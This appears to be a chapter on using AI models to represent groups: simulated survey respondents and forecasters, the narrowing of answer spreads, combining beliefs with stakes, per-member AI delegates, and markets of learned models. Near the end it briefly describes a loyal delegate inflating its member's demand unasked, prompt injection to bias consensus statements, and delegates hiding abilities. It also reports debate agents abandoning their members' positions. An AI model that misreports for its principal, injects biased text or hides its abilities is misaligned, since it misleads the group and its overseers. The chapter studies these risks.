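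In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, using three pairs of models. In each pair, the *base* model had learned only to predict text, and the *post-trained* model had been trained further as an assistant. To draw answers, they had the models reply freely, as if in an interview, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. The table shows the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the whole population and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

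| Model | Drawing answers | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |

Giving each option 25 percent would score 0.271. The assistants' answers were much worse than this even split, and worse than the 95/5 model in the flood wall example. The base models' answers were only about as good as the even split on this measure, though they did clearly better on Wasserstein distance. Outsiders can't check whether the same trade-off holds for the strongest models, because the companies that make them don't release the base versions.

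Even if an AI system representing a town can accurately describe how residents' views are divided, that is no evidence that its own answers will reflect those divisions. A designer who wants simulated residents could ask the system what percentage of the town holds each view, then sample answers in those proportions.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can also describe one real respondent to a model and ask how that person would answer. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback reproduced a group's most common view rather than its range of views, and newer models still do.

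In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents from 66 countries and territories, based on each person's profile. Among people with similar incomes, Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions had 76 percent of the spread of the real answers, and those of the other five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had between 40 and 47 percent. But all six correctly predicted more varied answers among poor people than among rich people. Relative to each model's average spread, the spread fell with income about as steeply as in the human data for two models and somewhat more steeply for the other four. A model can thus be useful for finding which groups are most divided even if it understates how divided they are.

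The losses can be much less even. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used 10,000 answers from the same survey, covering six questions and 12 countries. The models received a description of about 60 words for each respondent, including their religion and how much they trusted others. GPT-4o kept 58 percent of the human spread and predicted 52.8 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 52.6 percent for always giving the most common answer to each question.

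The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3 70B that Ziaei had trained on other questions from the survey. It was right 57.9 percent of the time but kept only half the spread of the real answers. It kept 87 percent for Britain and 73 percent for the United States, but only 16 percent for Ethiopia and 11 percent for Nigeria. Checking accuracy alone would have missed this problem, since the model was right more often for Nigeria than for Britain. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Real answers varied, and the average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Six questions are too few to rank countries precisely, and Ziaei wrote every prompt in English.

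*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), a broader benchmark, compared 15 models with seven surveys. It similarly found that models given little information about each person reduced the variety among real people to a few simplified types.

### Training on real answers

Further training can restore the spread, depending on what it rewards. Suppose a model's reward for each answer is the share of real people who gave that answer. If 60 percent of people oppose the wall and 40 percent support it, a model that always opposes it earns 0.6, while one that opposes it 60 percent of the time earns an average of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This reward therefore favours always giving the majority answer over matching the population. When Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward of this kind, its accuracy rose from 38 to 47.5 percent,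 but its spread fell from 73 to 21 percent of the human level.

Ordinary *supervised fine-tuning* instead raises the log probability that the model gives to each real answer. If 60 percent of the training answers oppose the wall, the average log score is highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this with four small models on the World Values Survey and two American surveys.

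The researchers measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. Two answers match 52 percent of the time when opinion is split 60/40 and about 90 percent when it is split 95/5. Before training, three of the models typically produced matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real people in the same demographic group. After about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio for every model and survey was within 10 percent of the human level. With fewer examples, the model that had started closest to the human level moved well away from it, and on one survey its answers matched more than twice as often as people's did.

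Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently accurate model can't have badly wrong diversity. If $C$ is the probability that two answers match, $P$ the human distribution and $Q$ the model's, then

$$|C(P)-C(Q)| \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

where $D$ is the distance that appears in the penalty in RLHF. The reverse isn't true. A model that supports the wall 60 percent of the time, when 60 percent of residents oppose it, has exactly the right diversity and the wrong majority.

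This result seems to conflict with Ziaei's finding that training on survey answers reduced the spread. The difference is partly due to the training method. Ziaei's most accurate model learned from pairs of answers by *direct preference optimisation*, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another and doesn't aim to match how often people give each one. The way Ziaei measured the spread also contributes. The main tests recorded only the most probable answer for each person, so a model that gave "oppose" a probability of 0.6 would count as opposing the wall every time. This can't explain the whole difference, because sampling from the full probabilities changed only 3.7 percent of the Tulu model's answers and left its spread almost the same.

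### Simulated forecasters

Models produce some of their narrowest spreads when simulating beliefs about the future, which are closer to what a representative needs than opinions about values. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) simulated the European Central Bank's panel of professional forecasters by having GPT-4o play 2,368 different economists in each of 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, but the simulated economists hardly disagreed. The standard deviation of their forecasts was 0.04 percentage points for next year's inflation, compared with 0.24 for the real panel, and 0.02 for long-run unemployment, compared with 0.58.

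Removing the descriptions of the economists made no measurable difference to accuracy. However, the descriptions were of generic experts, not the panel's actual members, and every simulated economist received the same data and press release. Real forecasters use different models and sources, so the simulated economists probably disagreed too little partly because their prompts left out these differences.

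In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) simulated a Bank of England survey of households during the inflation of 2022 and 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 each respondent's age, income, housing and region, along with recent price rises. They used one round of the survey to adjust the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, and tested the model on the next round. The simulated answers matched the overall distribution and some differences between income groups quite well, but they matched individual respondents only weakly. Randomness can widen a distribution without putting the right beliefs in the right households. This matters if, for example, we want to know whether the people in a town who expect a flood live on the waterfront or up the hill.

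Information about what people believed earlier helps much more. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The researchers compared 6,075 simulated ratings with the real ones from 2002 to 2025. Within a typical quarter, the model reproduced 75 percent of the disagreement among the executives. It reproduced 90 percent when the prompt included the person's own past answers, but only 26 percent for people answering the survey for the first time. The model's ratings still helped predict a person's new answer after the researchers accounted for the previous answer, so the model was not simply repeating it.

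Their data also show that pooling ratings from different quarters can make a model seem to reproduce human disagreement better than it does. Across all the years, the simulated ratings had 92 percent of the human spread. But the model's average rating changed more from quarter to quarter than the executives' did, which made up for the missing disagreement within each quarter.

Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) reached a similar conclusion about households and experts in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*. They built agents from people's characteristics, earlier expectations and sources of information, then removed one component at a time. The earlier expectations contributed most to the shape of the distribution of the agents' expectations, but the agents still agreed with one another more than people did.

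Long interviews can also supply this personal information. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and built an agent for each. The agents reproduced the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the agents would get 68 percent right. All this suggests that a town could use a model to update an old survey of its residents, but not to replace the first survey.

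### Why the spread narrows

One reason a model's answers can vary too little is that it gives the most likely answer for each person. If a profile doesn't determine a person's answer, the most accurate single guess is the most common answer among people with that profile. Guessing this way for everybody removes most of the disagreement, even if the guesser knows exactly how the group's answers are distributed. Li (2025) proposes this explanation for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, whose answers about abortion and immigration were far more uniform than those of American voters. It also fits the results for executives, because their past answers contain much of what a short profile leaves out.

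The limited information in the 60-word profiles can't fully explain the lost spread. Ziaei calculates that the best possible guesses from those profiles would keep about 31 percent of the human spread on average. The Tulu model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it failed to reproduce differences that the profiles did contain.

The matched pairs in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study show that training models to be assistants contributes, but it is less clear that preference training is the stage responsible. Ziaei followed one family of models through its training. The "Western" column below covers Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and the last column covers the other seven countries.

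| Stage | Answers correct | Spread kept, Western | Spread kept, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 121% | 122% |
| After supervised training on instructions | 51.2% | 81% | 43% |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 86% | 49% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 83% | 45% |
| Preference-trained model, trained further on the survey | 57.9% | 76% | 33% |

Most of the loss came before preference training, which slightly widened the spread. Skobelev and colleagues cite work on other model families by Constantinos Karouzos and colleagues, who found the largest loss at the supervised stage in some models and at the preference stage in others. They also cite a study by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues suggesting that preference training could narrow answers because raters tend to favour familiar wording, even when two answers are equally correct. Returning to the base model's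 spread would not be ideal, because the base model varied more than people did and was right only half the time, so some of its variety was probably noise.

Having less training data about non-Western populations is not, by itself, a good explanation for why models flatten them. In the table, the base model had no gap between the two groups of countries, and Qwen 3.5 9B had almost none at any stage. Ziaei considers this common explanation plausible but didn't measure it.

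The evidence on whether models stereotype groups is mixed. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the assistants made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really were, while the base models made them about 70 percent as large. A model that stereotyped would make Democrats too similar to one another and too different from Republicans. But Powdthavee's models didn't rely on a single label. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same 2,000 profiles with every possible income, a higher income raised the predicted satisfaction but didn't steadily change its spread. Removing income from the profiles barely changed the pattern of greater variety among the poor, so the model must have drawn that pattern from the rest of the profile.

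Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant's range may also be limited because, when asked to play a voter, it is one character imitating another. They acknowledge that training may instead simply make a model's output less random. Nobody has yet run an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Who expects a flood, and who would lose most

Suppose a model overcame all these problems and matched every survey question exactly. It could still mislead the council. Consider two members, one of whom gives a flood a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. One would lose 100 units in a flood and the other would lose 10, on a common scale. A barrier that prevents all the damage costs 50. If the worried member has more to lose, their total expected loss, each judged by their own belief, is

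$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10 = 82,$$

and the barrier is worth building. If the worried member has less to lose, it is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 100 = 28,$$

and it isn't. Yet a survey about flood risk gives the same result in both cases, and so does a survey about losses. A model could have a total variation distance of zero on each question and give no indication of which case is true.

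In general, for $n$ members with beliefs $p_i$ and losses $L_i$,

$$\sum_i p_i L_i = n\left(\bar p\,\bar L + \text{cov}(p,L)\right),$$

where bars mark averages and the covariance measures whether worry and stakes rise together. Here the averages are 0.5 and 55, and the covariance is 13.5 in the first case and −13.5 in the second. A system that used only the averages would calculate an expected loss of 55 and build the barrier either way, much as averaging led to a wall that neither Ruth nor Carl wanted.

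If the representative replaced everyone's beliefs with a hydrologist's estimate, it would need only the total loss of 110. The link between members' beliefs and their stakes matters when the representative is supposed to respect members' own expectations.

Models may be especially unreliable about such links. Powdthavee notes that in earlier work, simulated populations often showed stronger relationships between people's characteristics than real populations did. If a town were made up of many pairs like this one, and the worried member had more to lose in half of them, the average expected loss would be 55 per pair. A model that assumed the people with most at stake were always the most worried would estimate the loss at 82 and recommend a barrier costing 60 per pair, which is more than the loss it would prevent. That assumption is plausible but can be wrong. Residents of the Rhode Island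 coast, for example, were less worried about floods than their inland neighbours.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this problem by generating a whole set of answers for each simulated person. It also warns that simulated answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. A council that still wanted to use a model could ask a random sample of residents about both their forecasts and their possible losses, and keep those answers out of the model's training and prompts. It could then scale up the sample's total expected loss to the whole population and check whether the simulated town's total matches.

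## Would one AI delegate for each member work better than one shared system?

A town could keep each resident's forecasts and losses together by giving everyone a separate AI *delegate* that acts only for them. Ruth's delegate would use her flood probability of 0.8 and her possible loss of 20 units, and Carl's would use 0.3 and 50. A procedure would then combine the delegates' votes, bids or statements. Both delegates would vote against the original flood wall, because each member's taxes for it would exceed that member's expected loss. The shared system built the wall because it averaged beliefs and added utilities without comparing taxes and expected loss for each member.

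Separate delegates also make each member's influence easier to trace. The council can rerun a vote without Carl's delegate and see whether the result changes. With a reward model trained on pooled choices, the council would have to remove Carl's choices and retrain the model.

### From an interview to a consensus statement

The platform *Habermolt* is a working example. By May 2026 it had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 deliberations. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it uses in every deliberation it joins. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges its notes sufficient for, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. It can do this without the user knowing at the time. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

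Any agent can read all the opinions and propose a *candidate statement*, a position the whole group might accept. Every agent ranks the candidates, and the platform picks a winner by the *Schulze method*, a voting rule in which a candidate wins if it beats every other one in pairwise comparisons. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of majorities, and the strength of each chain is its smallest majority. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 75 rank the wall above pumps, 65 rank pumps above insurance, and 60 rank insurance above the wall. The chain from the wall through pumps to insurance has a strength of 65, and the chain from insurance to the wall has a strength of 60, so the wall wins.

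If an agent adds a candidate later, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents move it. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that a language model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them. But only 8 of 91 users with an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the notes also doesn't change the agent's earlier contributions to similar deliberations.

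The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were also rather alike. Their average similarity within a deliberation was 0.745 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves wrote opinions that were about as similar (0.747), though they presumably used a wider range of models. When an agent's notes contain little about a topic, the model probably falls back on its own default opinion, and an interview recovers some of the lost variety. But only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and the people who completed them may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

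### Statements people recognise and statements officials can use

The platform's developers compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the results. To measure how well a statement represented the group, they compared it with a baseline from each agent's point of view and counted how often it won. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on it, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). Each cell lists the OpenAI judge's figure first.

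| Method | Wins against baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes a statement from all opinions (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Same, with a request to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Same, with a request for the strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Agents write and rank candidates, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley-Terry scores | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
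| One model writes varied candidates, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Same, with distinctive minority positions | 14% / 23% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Candidates tied to each user's opinion, agents rank them | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Same candidates, a judge picks the most acceptable of the top three | 23% / 42% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Same candidates, the most disagreeable wins | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

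No method came first on both measures. Naming an actor or a deadline loses some people, so a statement that everyone recognises tends to stay general. "Protect all residents fairly from floods" might please the whole town without telling the council whether to build anything. The size of this trade-off depends on which AI model judges the statements. With the Anthropic model as judge, the specific statement represented people almost as well as the Schulze winner did, but with the OpenAI model it did much worse than the baseline. Nobody asked the users how well the statements represented them. The agents on the live platform also had weeks to write and rank their candidate statements, while the other methods worked in a single round, so the platform's lead may partly reflect the extra time.

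### Does a delegate know what its member wants?

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI agent can learn one person's attitude to risk. They had 267 people in the United States choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent saw only the person's earlier choices, and another saw only the instructions. Ellis and Huang then compared each agent's choices with the person's own choices in the new pairs.

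An agent given 13 of a person's earlier choices was right 74 percent of the time, and one given written instructions was right 71 percent of the time. An agent with no information about the person was right 65 percent of the time, so even 13 choices added only 9 percentage points. Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as the choices weren't too easy.

The errors came mostly from how people described themselves. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent. Written instructions did worst for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory, for example by preferring a certain prize to a larger risky one, but switching to the larger prize when the chances of winning either were cut by the same factor. People also couldn't tell which agent suited them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate,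 56 percent picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The lotteries came with stated odds, so neither agent had to learn what anyone believed. A flood delegate would have to learn this, and it can't separate Ruth's forecast from her stakes by looking only at her purchases, so it should ask her for the forecast directly.

Political choices are about as hard to predict. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. Six models, all now old, learned from half of the participants and predicted the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political leaning. The best four were right 69 to 77 percent of the time. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and for graduates than for non-graduates, even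 after training on equal numbers of each. Individual delegates would therefore represent some members less accurately than others.

The same predictions were more useful for the group as a whole. Proposals' win rates among a random 5 percent of participants accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in their win rates among all participants. Adding a model's predictions for other people raised this to about 75 percent. Delegates can therefore improve a survey even if they are often wrong about individuals.

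Jarrett and colleagues tested AI stand-ins on British discussion groups, judging them by the outcomes they led to. Participants wrote opinions, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. When models trained on such discussions wrote everyone's criticisms instead, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. However, another model estimated that agreement, and people still wrote the opinions.

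Replacing people's criticisms with ones from untrained models significantly lowered the estimated agreement, whether one person's criticism was replaced or everyone's. But when a different language model compared the final statements, replacing one criticism made less difference than replacing them all, probably because the mediator tended to ignore outlying criticisms. A poor delegate can therefore look better than it is if the procedure would have ignored its member anyway. Trained models could also be poor delegates. In one example, a participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller trained model only praised the draft.

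### Delegates that argue or bargain

Delegates that start with the right views may not keep them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had groups of six simulated Koreans debate policy questions for three rounds. Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides. On six of seven questions, groups ended with similar positions whether they had started all in favour, all against or evenly split.

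Most of this movement did not come from persuasion. The researchers repeated the debates with agents that could see only their own earlier remarks, and with five of the six models tested, they ended up with nearly the same positions as before. An observer could not have noticed the problem from the quality of the discussion, because debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on justification, respect and responsiveness as those in which many did. Restating an agent's starting position in a single line greatly reduced the movement. Ruth's delegate should therefore be reminded of her position in every round and ask her before giving it up.

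If the delegate also judges what is good for Ruth, the model's own views have more room to influence its decisions. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, this drift toward the model's views was strongest for Republican and lower-income voters, and it was greater in larger models.

Delegates can bring clearer benefits in bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different games, they could use an AI adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on their own offers, or a delegate that traded for them. Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains, and its offers also helped players who weren't using it. The adviser's suggestions were as good as the delegate's offers, but people often changed or ignored them. Still, only 19 percent of participants liked the delegate best,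 compared with 44 percent for the adviser.

The game fixed what each chip was worth to each player, so the delegate didn't have to discover anyone's preferences. In real bargaining, it would also have to keep its member's secrets and stay within the member's instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) sets up 1,764 paired scenarios to test this, with a scripted opponent so that differences in the results come from the agent.

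### Markets of learned models

Delegates could also combine their members' forecasts by trading. Machine learning researchers have already built small markets of this kind. In *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012), the traders are classifiers, programs that assign probabilities to an item's possible labels. Each classifier bets on the labels, and the market's prices become the joint prediction.

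As with Ruth and Carl, logarithmic utility gives a linear pool and constant absolute risk aversion gives a logarithmic pool. With constant relative risk aversion and coefficient $g$, each trader invests as though it had logarithmic utility and the belief

$$\tilde p_i(k) \propto p_i(k)^{1/g}\,c_k^{\,1-1/g},$$

where $p_i(k)$ is its own probability for label $k$ and $c_k$ is the price. A cautious trader thus moves part of the way towards the market. If Ruth and Carl have equal wealth and $g = 2$, the price of flood cover is about 0.558, and they bet as though their probabilities were 0.69 and 0.42. That is why Ruth gains less from a flood than she would with logarithmic utility.

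Splitting one trader into two identical traders with half the wealth each also doesn't change prices in these markets. Under constant absolute risk aversion, by contrast, wealth doesn't affect influence, so the same split doubles the weight of the trader's opinion. This difference matters for software delegates because they are easy to copy.

Storkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of updating traders' wealth. If traders bet their wealth on one item after another, their wealth follows Bayes' rule, and eventually a single trader usually owns nearly everything. If they instead divide their wealth equally among all the training items and bet on them at once, repeating this leads to the best mixture of traders. Suppose floods occur in 60 percent of cases. After betting on 100 cases one at a time, Ruth would be over 6,000 times as rich as Carl, and the price would be close to her 0.8. Betting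 on all the cases at once would eventually leave her with 60 percent of the wealth and bring the price to the correct value of 0.6. A designer who expects every member to be partly right should prefer the second method.

In the main experiment, the traders were 20 decision trees taken from a *random forest*, a standard method that averages the predictions of many such trees. On all seven datasets, a market of trees with different levels of caution gave better probabilities than the forest. On the largest dataset, the choice of utility function helped more than the changes in wealth. But caution was only a setting that improved predictions, and the trees had no stake in the answers. The correct labels also settled every bet, and a town may not have correct answers to settle its own.

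Researchers have since proposed wagering systems for language models' forecasts, and AI delegates have traded real goods in a market. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell. The employees' agents then negotiated without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

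In parallel runs where nobody carried out the deals, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these runs and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

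Giving everyone the same model would remove that inequality, but all the delegates would then share its mistakes. If each one relied on the same outdated flood map to fill the gaps in its member's views, a thousand votes would be no more reliable than one. Using models from several companies helps only somewhat, since Spiro found that their forecasting errors were strongly correlated too. Delegates using the same model can still behave differently, though. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Imas and colleagues found that deals between agents following people's written prompts varied more than deals between the people themselves. Some of that variety may come from how well people write prompts, and skill at writing prompts is no better a reason for unequal results than wealth.

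### What members tell their delegates

Members also choose how much to reveal. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a simple model. If a member wants $\theta$ and the AI's default guess is $\mu$, the delegate's expected position is

$$\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu,$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. Revealing more takes effort, and the group's decision is the average of the delegates' positions.

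Suppose Ruth wants the town to spend 8 million on flood defences, Carl wants 2 million, and the model's default is 4 million. If neither tells their delegate anything, the town spends 4 million. If Ruth reveals enough for $\lambda = 0.5$, her delegate asks for 6 million while Carl's still asks for 4 million, and the town spends 5 million. That is further from what Carl wants, so he has more reason to brief his own delegate. If he had also wanted 8 million, Ruth's effort would have helped him and he might have stayed silent. Chen and colleagues prove that members on opposite sides of the default reveal more in response to each other, while those on the same side rely on one another. A group whose members agree with one another but differ from the model can therefore end up with a decision too close to the model's default.

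Their members can withhold information but not lie. If Ruth could lie, she would gain by exaggerating. The town would spend 5 million if everyone reported fully and honestly, but it would spend the 8 million she wants if her delegate asked for 14 million. A loyal delegate might do this without being asked. In a larger group, using the median instead of the average would remove the incentive to exaggerate, if each member only wants spending to be as close as possible to their own figure.

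Delegates that submit text can cheat in other ways. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also studies *prompt injection*, in which someone words a contribution so that the AI writing the consensus statement favours one view or suppresses another. A delegate might also have aims of its own. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses how to reward AI agents for honest reports when their aims are unknown and they can hide abilities but not fake them.

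Even perfectly faithful delegates need a rule for combining what they submit. Suppose a new wall would lower Ruth's and Mira's utility by 8 units each and raise Carl's by 20. The delegates would reject the wall in a majority vote, but they would approve it under a rule that added up utilities. If each delegate had a veto, the town would build the wall only if Carl could compensate the other two. A faithful delegate also doesn't protect its member from a false belief. Delegates for the two duellists would agree to the duel because each man expects to win, and someone would have to decide whether that agreement should count.
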